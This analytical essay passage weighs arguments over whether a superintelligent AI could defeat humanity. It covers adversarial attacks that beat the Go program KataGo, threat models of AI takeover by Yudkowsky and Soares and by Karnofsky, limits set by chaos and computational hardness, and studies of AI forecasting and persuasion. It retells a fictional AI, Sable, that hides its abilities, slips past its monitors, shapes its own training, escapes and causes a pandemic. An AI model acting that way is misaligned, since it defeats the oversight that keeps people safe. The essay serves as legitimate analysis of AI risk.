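The weaker player wins if given a large enough advantage in material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400, given an extra rook, would score 50 per cent against its engine in a slow game, so most grandmasters should be able to beat it at those odds. Xiong won at queen-for-knight odds even at blitz, though several other grandmasters had failed. Even a perfect player couldn't win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

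Go players saw the same limit in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against the program KataGo, starting each with two extra stones on the board. Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026) puts the stones' value at about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points.

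Shin Jin-seo began the deciding game with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *World No. 1 Go Player Comes Back to Beat KataGo* (2026). He won by eleven and a half points, and Seoul Shinmun's *Shin Jin-seo's Dramatic Comeback Win Against KataGo* (2026) credits his strategy of avoiding fights and holding on to territory. Three games are not many, and KataGo had much less time than he did. But the best human players had lost to AI in even games by four games to one in 2016 and three to nil in 2017, so the two-stone handicap was a large advantage.

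Before there were strong Go programs, players guessed that a top professional would need about three extra stones to have a chance against God. If that is roughly right, no program will ever beat the best humans at a much larger handicap. Nobody knows where the corresponding limit lies in a conflict between an AI and humanity, or how the AI's starting disadvantage compares with a handicap of a rook or two stones.

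Lee's comparison may overstate that disadvantage. A chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, but an AI might be able to hire people or win them over. Shin also knew he was playing a stronger opponent, and he used his lead to keep the game simple from the first move. Governments' greater resources would help only if they recognised the conflict and used those resources in time.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

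People who start with more material could also hope to find a flaw in the AI's play. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, a page of the supplement. They call it "Hollywood logic" to imagine that a superintelligence must have a critical flaw, such as being unable to understand love, and say that real AIs have nothing analogous.

They are right that an AI doesn't have to have a flaw of that kind, but KataGo, a real AI, did have a critical weakness. Wang and colleagues found it by training a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run a copy of KataGo on any position, but they did not use the numbers inside its neural network. Go programs usually train by playing themselves. The adversary trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.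 It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which exploited a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

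This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When the researchers let KataGo search ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour each time on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

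The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the adversary, which is bad at Go. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next, all the way around. KataGo's rating is a good guide to how it will do against opponents who are trying to play good Go, but almost no help in predicting how it will do against one who has found a weakness in its play.

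People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, with no help from a computer while he played. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat anyone. In the odds games, skill overcame a material disadvantage, but here a much weaker player overcame a far larger disadvantage because he knew about a single flaw in the bot's play.

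KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding ring positions to its training. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test against a 2023 version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues gave the adversary more training, it won 47 per cent of its games against that version, even with KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own approach of training KataGo on many more ring positions. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions a move. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat KataGo again. The last adversary won 42 per cent of games against KataGo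 with the same amount of search. Another, trained from an early checkpoint with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

The third defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from how the original network processes the board. The new program was good enough to win two out of three games against professionals, but an adversary beat it 78 per cent of the time. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) had more success with a network that combines the two types, which substantially reduced the original attack's average success rate from about 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues note that a hybrid of this kind is still vulnerable, and this one hasn't faced an adversary trained specifically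 against it.

The flaw may still be fixable. Every defence increased the compute needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any single fixed attack took little compute. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might remove the flaw completely. But the results show that an AI can be far better than any human at a game and still make a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid in a few minutes.

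A superintelligence might be harder to exploit in this way. KataGo can't read about the ring attack or investigate why it keeps losing, and it doesn't learn during a match. A superintelligence could presumably do all three. The researchers also had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on and could lose to it as often as they liked, whereas people at war with a superintelligence might have only one chance.

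On the other hand, an AI company has copies of its own models and can look inside them as well as run them. It could use other programs to search for weaknesses before any conflict began. Finding the flaw in KataGo took that kind of search. Go players had been using the program for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. A weakness found this way would be useful only if the AI still had it when the conflict started, and an AI that could retrain itself might have removed it by then.

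## Must the argument describe at least one way humanity could lose?

Someone who loses to Stockfish can replay the game to see how they lost. Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting a defeat that hasn't happened, so they have to decide how much to say about how it would happen, and critics object whether they say a lot or a little.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim looks untestable if they describe no way humanity could lose. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled a critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (included in the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). But once Yudkowsky and Soares describe a specific route to defeat, readers can attack its details as science fiction. They anticipated this, and *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "impossible sci-fi technology" among the objections that the chapter answers.

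Describing a way humanity could lose breaks the prediction into parts, and people can check some of those separately, such as whether an AI can hide an ability from the people training it. The whole prediction still can't be tested, because nobody can safely build a misaligned superintelligence to see who wins. Even a very believable description would show only that humanity *could* lose, whereas the book claims that it would.

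Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 6 that the losers of a conflict with a superintelligence couldn't be expected to name what beat them, but they then tell a three-chapter story about how humanity could lose.

### The cavalry regiment of 1825

The officers of a cavalry regiment in 1825 could not have listed the weapons a modern army would use against them, because they had never heard of radar or guided missiles. An officer would still have been wrong to insist on knowing exactly how his regiment would lose before believing that it would.

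This is a good reply to anyone who can't see how a superintelligence would win and concludes that it couldn't. Failing to think of a weapon is poor evidence that none is possible.

But the modern army in the comparison arrives with weapons, fuel, ammunition and trained soldiers. Millions of people spent two centuries producing all that, and a newly trained AI would have none of it. A closer comparison might be a modern engineer stranded in 1825 with only what she knows. She would know that machine guns are possible, but to build one she would need better steel, precise machine tools and the cooperation of many people, and the cavalry could stop her before she finished.

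The choice of date matters too. A regiment of 1625 would probably lose to an army of 1825, but its officers would recognise the muskets, cannon, horsemen and nearly everything else on the field. Two centuries of progress don't always produce weapons the earlier side couldn't have imagined. Whether a superintelligence would have such weapons depends on how much useful technology is still undiscovered and how fast an AI could find and build it.

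In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper agrees that a superintelligence could win but prefers a comparison with parents and children. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that their parents can text each other. They are amazed when an adult sees superglue on the floor and on a five-year-old's hands and works out what happened. Inexperienced people can't tell which clues will give them away to someone experienced. Piper thinks many plans for imprisoning or deceiving a superintelligence resemble five-year-olds' plans to raid the cookies.

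Her comparison doesn't depend on undiscovered weapons, so it should persuade some people who regard those as speculation. But it has the same weakness about starting positions. Parents defeat their children partly because they own the house and control the money, not only because they plan better.

### The story of Sable

In the second part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics problems. Sable starts to think in ways that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise, and concludes that it could achieve more outside the company's control. It influences its own further training so that later copies will follow its plan. Once businesses are using Sable, it gets a copy of itself running where nobody is watching. Over the next few months it gathers money, computers and human helpers, and sabotages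 rival AI projects. Then it causes a pandemic, which leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and on robots to replace dead workers. About three years after its training, it works out how to redesign itself without changing its goals and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It builds molecular machines and uses up the Earth, and any remaining humans die.

Sable has more or less won by the time it becomes a superintelligence. The story therefore shows humanity losing to something weaker than a superintelligence, which is more than chapter 6 needs. That makes the story relevant to Kraus's doubts about only moderately superhuman AIs, but also harder to believe than one in which the AI starts with every advantage.

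Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and they write in the coda to the story that the only real prediction is that humanity would lose. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the scenario because it was plausible and easy to write, and set it close to the present because a later setting would have needed more invented detail. They suggest that the story could also have begun with AI stalling for years until someone found a better algorithm, or with AI improving gradually, without a breakthrough, until the world's AIs could push humanity aside if they acted together.

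They also made the events slower and easier to follow than they thought necessary. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and had it become a superintelligence almost at once. They considered this entirely plausible but thought readers wouldn't find it so.

When a writer uses a story to make a forecast, details make the story more convincing by helping readers picture events, but each detail is another thing that could turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares know this, and describe their story as more plausible than the real future and therefore less realistic.

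Kraus finds the humans in the story harder to believe than the AI. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically, and there is no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but always blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus thinks these assumptions are unrealistic now and would be even less realistic in a world where people had watched AIs as capable as Sable being developed.

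Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, say in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they put Galvanic towards the paranoid end of the range of AI companies. They gave it AI supervisors and traps to catch misbehaviour so that Sable would have something to overcome. They expect the most reckless real company to be worse, and they argue that this is the company that matters. That is a reasonable answer about Galvanic, since a single careless developer might be enough for humanity to lose, but it doesn't explain why governments, customers and rival companies would all miss what was happening for years.

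Some of Sable's abilities are also invented. It has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and can think as a single mind across 200,000 chips. AI in Context, a video channel run by 80,000 Hours, retold the story without these features, using an AI that reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the team wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This is a fair defence against the charge that the whole story depends on imaginary technology. But in the book, Galvanic's alarm fails because Sable's thoughts have drifted into a form that the alarm wasn't trained to recognise. If an AI reasons in words, its developers have a better chance of reading its plans, and the story needs another reason why they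 don't.

### Ten steps and ten routes

Suppose a takeover requires ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. So a reader could think each step in a story was very likely and still expect the whole story to be false.

A reader could think each of an AI's routes to power was unlikely to work and still expect the AI to win. If the AI has ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The AI needs only one to work, so it has about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

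Yudkowsky and Soares try to get this benefit in their story by giving Sable several options at many of its steps. Extra options can greatly improve a plan's chances. For example, if a plan has ten steps and only one way to take each, and each way works 60 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. With three independent ways to take each step, each equally likely to work, it succeeds about 52 per cent of the time.

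All these benefits depend on the routes failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that a single obstacle might block every route, such as people noticing what the AI is doing before it has much power. In the table below, each route still has a 10 per cent chance of working overall, but the chance of a shared obstacle varies.

| Chance that one obstacle blocks every route | Chance that at least one of 10 routes works | Chance that at least one of 50 routes works |
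|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the row that gives 45 per cent, the obstacle is absent half the time, so a route that works 10 per cent of the time overall must work 20 per cent of the time when the obstacle is absent. The chance that at least one of ten such routes works is then 89 per cent, and half of that is about 45 per cent. Adding routes can never raise the AI's chance above 50 per cent in that row, and in the bottom row ten routes are no better than one.

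Shared causes make a series of steps more likely to succeed as a whole. An AI that can carry out the first five steps of a plan can probably carry out the sixth as well. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent. If success at every step depends mainly on how capable the AI is, that chance could be much closer to 90 per cent than to 35.

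The argument therefore doesn't need to describe any particular way humanity could lose. It does need some reason to believe that there are many ways and that no single obstacle is likely to block them all. A list of clever attacks, however long, doesn't supply that reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. That would be true if the stories came from people with different views about what intelligence can do. But a hundred stories by the same two writers would share the first one's assumptions, including any that were wrong.

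Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align, which contradicts chapter 4, or unrealistically weak, which contradicts chapter 6. But a reader who thinks chapter 6 exaggerates the power of intelligence will naturally write about a weaker AI, and pointing out the contradiction won't change that reader's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case rests on the first part of the book rather than on their story about an AI called Sable. The story can help people understand chapter 6's argument, but it isn't further evidence for it.

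Kraus reads the story as a list of places where people could stop an AI. He suggests, for example, that companies could take warning signs more seriously and guard their models better. He also proposes having cheap language models continuously read other AIs' memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice. If this monitoring worked, it would make almost any secret plan harder, whatever weapon the plan involved.

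### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were a genius. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that each AI can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer and, for the sake of argument, that the AIs are coordinating to overthrow humanity.

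He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that, if the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

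At first, people would still outnumber the AIs. Karnofsky expects the AIs to catch up by earning money to rent more computers and by finding ways to run more copies of themselves on each one. Their economy could eventually be as large as the human one. They would also need a place where people couldn't switch them off, and he thinks they could get one by recruiting people to rent or buy property for them. He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

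This version avoids the 1825 problem because groups of people already earn money, recruit allies and do research, so readers don't have to assume that undiscovered weapons exist. Some of it is also easy to check, because analysts can count computer chips and measure the cost of running a model. An estimated 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, but his figure is for how many copies could run if someone used all the training hardware to run them.

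But Karnofsky has to assume that hundreds of millions of separate AIs would want the same outcome, keep their plans secret and act together. A single AI that reported the others might ruin the plan. He thinks that many AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity, as people do before a revolution. In the book, Sable's copies cooperate because they share memories and a plan, but Yudkowsky and Soares then have to show that one AI could become much more capable than everything opposing it. Karnofsky argues only that AIs like these *could* defeat humanity and that this is worrying enough, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity wouldn't stand a chance.

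Much of what the book says about superintelligence assumes that greater intelligence keeps being useful, while Karnofsky's argument assumes that large groups of AIs wouldn't betray each other. Someone who rejects only one of these assumptions still has to answer the other argument. Together, the arguments give more reason to expect an AI victory than either does alone. But some obstacles could stop the AIs in either case, because they must go undetected long enough to become secure and keep their computers running without help from people who have turned against them.

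### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Sable's abilities is no longer fictional. Galvanic gives it problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In the passage AI in Context quotes from the book, Sable could prove the hypothesis but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention. Kraus, reviewing the book in December 2025, called the hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

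On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered, in his words, "working with Claude", the company's AI (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several other checking programs had accepted the proof.

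That was fourteen months after the book came out. Anyone who dismissed Sable in 2025 because its mathematical ability sounded like science fiction was using a poor test of what would happen. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't count this as a successful forecast, because they said the story's details were not predictions.

The real proof also came about differently. Sable works alone and has sixteen hours. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account of months of repeated work in which Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he started the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to another where he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof shows that an AI and an expert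 could prove the hypothesis together, which is less than Sable could do.

Claude also behaved differently from Sable. In an earlier attempt on the same problem, it failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result. Anthropic reports that it volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. This is only mild evidence against the idea that an AI this good at mathematics would hide its abilities, because an AI that successfully concealed an ability would leave no public record of it.

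In the story, Sable, the AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, starts planning its escape the same night. The real proof led to no takeover, so mathematical ability evidently doesn't bring everything else in the story with it. Yudkowsky and Soares never said it would, and they gave Sable other abilities and goals. Still, the mathematician Kit Yates writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that AI may have overtaken humans in the most difficult of all mental endeavours. If he is right, AI could master the hardest thinking people do before it could run the world. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step and a failed attempt does no harm. An AI planning to deceive a government has no such checker, and may find out whether the plan works only by trying it.

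## How much more could a greater intelligence foresee and control?

A mind could be far more intelligent than any person and gain very little from it. In noughts and crosses, a genius can only draw against a careful ten-year-old, and nobody can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. How far a mind could surpass humans is therefore a separate question from how much that would help it in a conflict. Lee, for example, expects AI to surpass human intelligence but disputes how much power this would bring.

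### Ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind could be far more intelligent than humans. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences.

Their estimate of speed is a short calculation. A transistor, the tiny switch inside a computer chip, can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose a chip needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of a single firing, or spike. It can then do the work of a million spikes in a row every second, which is 10,000 times as many as a neuron manages:

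1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

To a mind running at that speed, a person who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take more than a day.

The least certain number in the estimate is the thousand switches in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares mean it to be generous, since it allows the strength of a spike to change a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the one before. But it covers only what a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row. Another thousand would halve the machine's estimated speed advantage. The general conclusion holds even if the number is far too low, since a machine that needed a hundred thousand switches for the whole job would still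 think a hundred times faster than a person.

The calculation estimates what existing chips could do if somebody knew how to arrange them, which nobody does. It also leaves out the quality of thought, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as an advantage an AI would have in addition to speed. But speed doesn't always make up for poor thinking. The Go program KataGo, for example, still lost most of its games to the ring attack when researchers gave it far longer to think.

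Improving the quality of a mind may also take a great deal of computing power. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that nearly the whole range of human IQs, about 90 points, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in the computing power needed to train a mind. At that rate, an IQ of 3000, which people on the site have suggested, would take around 10^64 times as much as an average person's. The post considers such figures highly implausible. But a mind trained with only a thousand times the average computing power would have an IQ of about 235, beyond the human range. IQ tests rank people against other people, so neither number is a literal measurement. Still, even if intelligence grows this slowly with computing power, there seems to be plenty of room for minds more intelligent than ours.

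### Twelve bounces

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain why no real mind could come close to such an intellect in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

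Their argument is about chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through an example. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so

error after n bounces = starting error × 5^n

Twelve bounces multiply the error by about 244 million. An atom is roughly a ten-millionth of a millimetre wide, so a player who knew the ball's starting position to within an atom's width would, after twelve bounces, be wrong by about 2.4 centimetres, the size of a disk.

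To predict the ball's position to within 2.4 centimetres after three bounces, the player has to know its starting position to within a fifth of a millimetre. Predicting six bounces just as accurately takes 125 times more precision, and predicting nine takes 125 times more again. A player with instruments 125 times better than a rival's can therefore predict only three more bounces. At some point better instruments stop helping, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum to the uncertainty.

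The weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for that place. People can still predict the average behaviour of many chaotic systems, and a superintelligence might do this better. In some systems, though, even the averages change chaotically.

Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically too. They think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour impossible to predict, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atom-sized uncertainties into different decisions. If they are right, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a person. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of scenario that would then be doubtful. An AI locked in a box says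 something that makes you use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends in catastrophe.

A sensible AI wouldn't choose a plan that relies on predicting unpredictable things. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader replied that a capable AI would look for other plans. Another reader, commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, said that only a fool gets into situations where he has to perform like a genius when he could have avoided them. Good pinball players, for example, try to keep the ball away from the disks.

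Controlling a system also takes much less foresight than predicting it. If you balance a broom upright on your palm, any lean grows exponentially, and if you held your hand still, you couldn't predict where the broom would be in a minute. But a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving a little at a time. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would have to predict only one bounce ahead. Chaos therefore protects humanity less than it first appears to. It still gives some protection, because an AI that corrects its plan at every step has to keep watching and acting, and if it is trying to stay hidden, it risks discovery each time.

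### Problems that stay hard

Some problems would be difficult even with perfect information. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route that visits 20 towns and returns home. A computer that checked a billion billion routes a second could try them all in less than a tenth of a second. With 30 towns, trying every route would take it about 140,000 years.

Mathematicians have much better methods than trying every route, and have found the shortest way round tens of thousands of points. But if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no method stays fast on every problem of this kind as the problems grow. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, says that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed answer is easy to check. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* points out that this limit would apply to every possible reasoner, and that a superintelligence planning or scheduling anything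 large would have to search through exponentially many possibilities. The essay allows that it might have better rules of thumb for the search.

Those rules of thumb could be enough. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, and a quick method always finds one at most 50% longer. Similarly, an AI would need only a plan that worked, not the best one. Some problems are hard to solve even approximately, and encryption relies on this kind of difficulty, since a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt the message. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to break strong encryption, though attackers who can't break a code often steal the key or trick someone who has it.

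Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why people might already be close to the limit at some task. The task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like forecasting next month's weather. A conflict would involve many tasks, and the AI would have some choice about which ones mattered. The odds-playing chess engine kept positions complicated because its extra skill counted there. Its opponents could look for simple positions, and people in a conflict with an AI might look for simple situations too.

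### Why Roosevelt ran the war and Fermi didn't

In his Understanding AI review, Lee uses Roosevelt and Fermi to argue that ideas need resources. He says that physicists could build an atomic bomb only because the government mobilised vast resources to enrich uranium, and that the political leaders who controlled those resources stayed in charge. He sees the same pattern in American politics today, where he thinks Donald Trump's wealth and fame have mattered at least as much as raw intelligence.

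In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone thinks that he was. When people imagine a superintelligence, they imagine much more of Fermi's kind of intelligence, and somebody then has to show that enough of it would give the superintelligence power like Stalin's.

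Fermi is a weaker example than he seems, because he and Roosevelt both wanted the Allies to win, and he wasn't trying to take control of the war from Roosevelt. He also had to sleep, could be in only one place, and couldn't have enriched the uranium by himself. Nobody knows what a million Fermis with their own plans would have done. But the example does show that even the best physicists needed factories and workers to build the bomb, and an AI would have to get both from somewhere.

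Lee also argues that some systems are too complex for any mind to predict, and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares in support. They write that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, it would produce something wildly different from the peacock's tail, and that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new life forms. Lee concludes that at some point even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments. Reason's reviewer similarly argues that societies and markets are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quick way to work out what they will do. On this view, an AI trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners.

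The two passages in the book don't quite contradict each other, because predicting what evolution will produce is different from designing something that works. No engineer in 1900 could have predicted the shape of every bridge built in the next century, but many could design one that stood up, partly because they chose designs they knew how to calculate. An AI could also choose organisms whose behaviour it could work out. How much this would help depends on whether any organism simple enough to predict would also be useful, and Lee may well be right on this point, since even a bacterium has thousands of interacting parts.

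The more general reply is that winning doesn't require perfect foresight, since generals win battles without being able to predict them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but says these limits wouldn't prevent it from outsmarting humanity.

That is correct, and it refutes the idea that unpredictability alone would save us. But limits that apply to both sides can still shrink the gap between them. In the pinball example, being 125 times as precise extended the prediction by three bounces. The AI in Lee's scenario starts far behind in resources, so it would have to be better by enough to make up the difference. How much better depends on the task, and researchers have compared current AIs with very good humans on two tasks that would matter, forecasting events and changing people's minds.

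### Forecasting the news

Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a lead so small that it could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer 2026 individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

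The Forecasting Research Institute separately compares AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. This is weaker evidence, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that the newer AIs answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly tracked the prediction-market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. An AI that copies the market can match good forecasters without any foresight of its own. Hatch has a commercial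 interest in human forecasters, but both objections are sound, though the first doesn't apply to the Metaculus result.

In little more than a year, AI has gone from far behind the best forecasters to roughly level with them. Nobody knows yet whether it will surpass them or stall. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) discusses this question, beginning with a study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues. The study found that prediction markets were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film takings, perhaps because most of the remaining uncertainty was unpredictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping team spending on players, and that professionals forecasting world events have already removed about three times as much uncertainty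 as the sports markets did.

Alexander puts the chance that AIs will end up far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent, but he expects the practical difference to be modest. If a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, his three methods suggest that the best possible AI would give it between 54 and 62 per cent. One method assumes that top forecasters are about as far from perfection as top chess players, a gap he puts at three pawns. He admits that these are back-of-the-envelope figures.

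An advantage of 4 to 12 points is much smaller than Stockfish's advantage over a human. It could add up over hundreds of separate decisions, as a small edge does over hundreds of hands of poker, but it wouldn't make one big gamble safe. The estimate also covers only events that the forecaster doesn't influence. An AI in a conflict would cause many of the events it had to predict, which should make some of them easier to predict, but its opponents would be trying to surprise it.

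### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is closer to steering, and AI already does it better than experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic instead.

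To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
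|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity that their firm had spent several years collecting for. Each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

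The most useful result for the argument about superintelligence comes from slowing the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words at a time and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It seems to have been winning by saying more, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. So the AI's advantage over the best debaters came from speed, the one thing the transistor calculation measures, and there was no sign that it understood people better than they did. A superintelligence might understand people better, but this experiment doesn't show what that would add.

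The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

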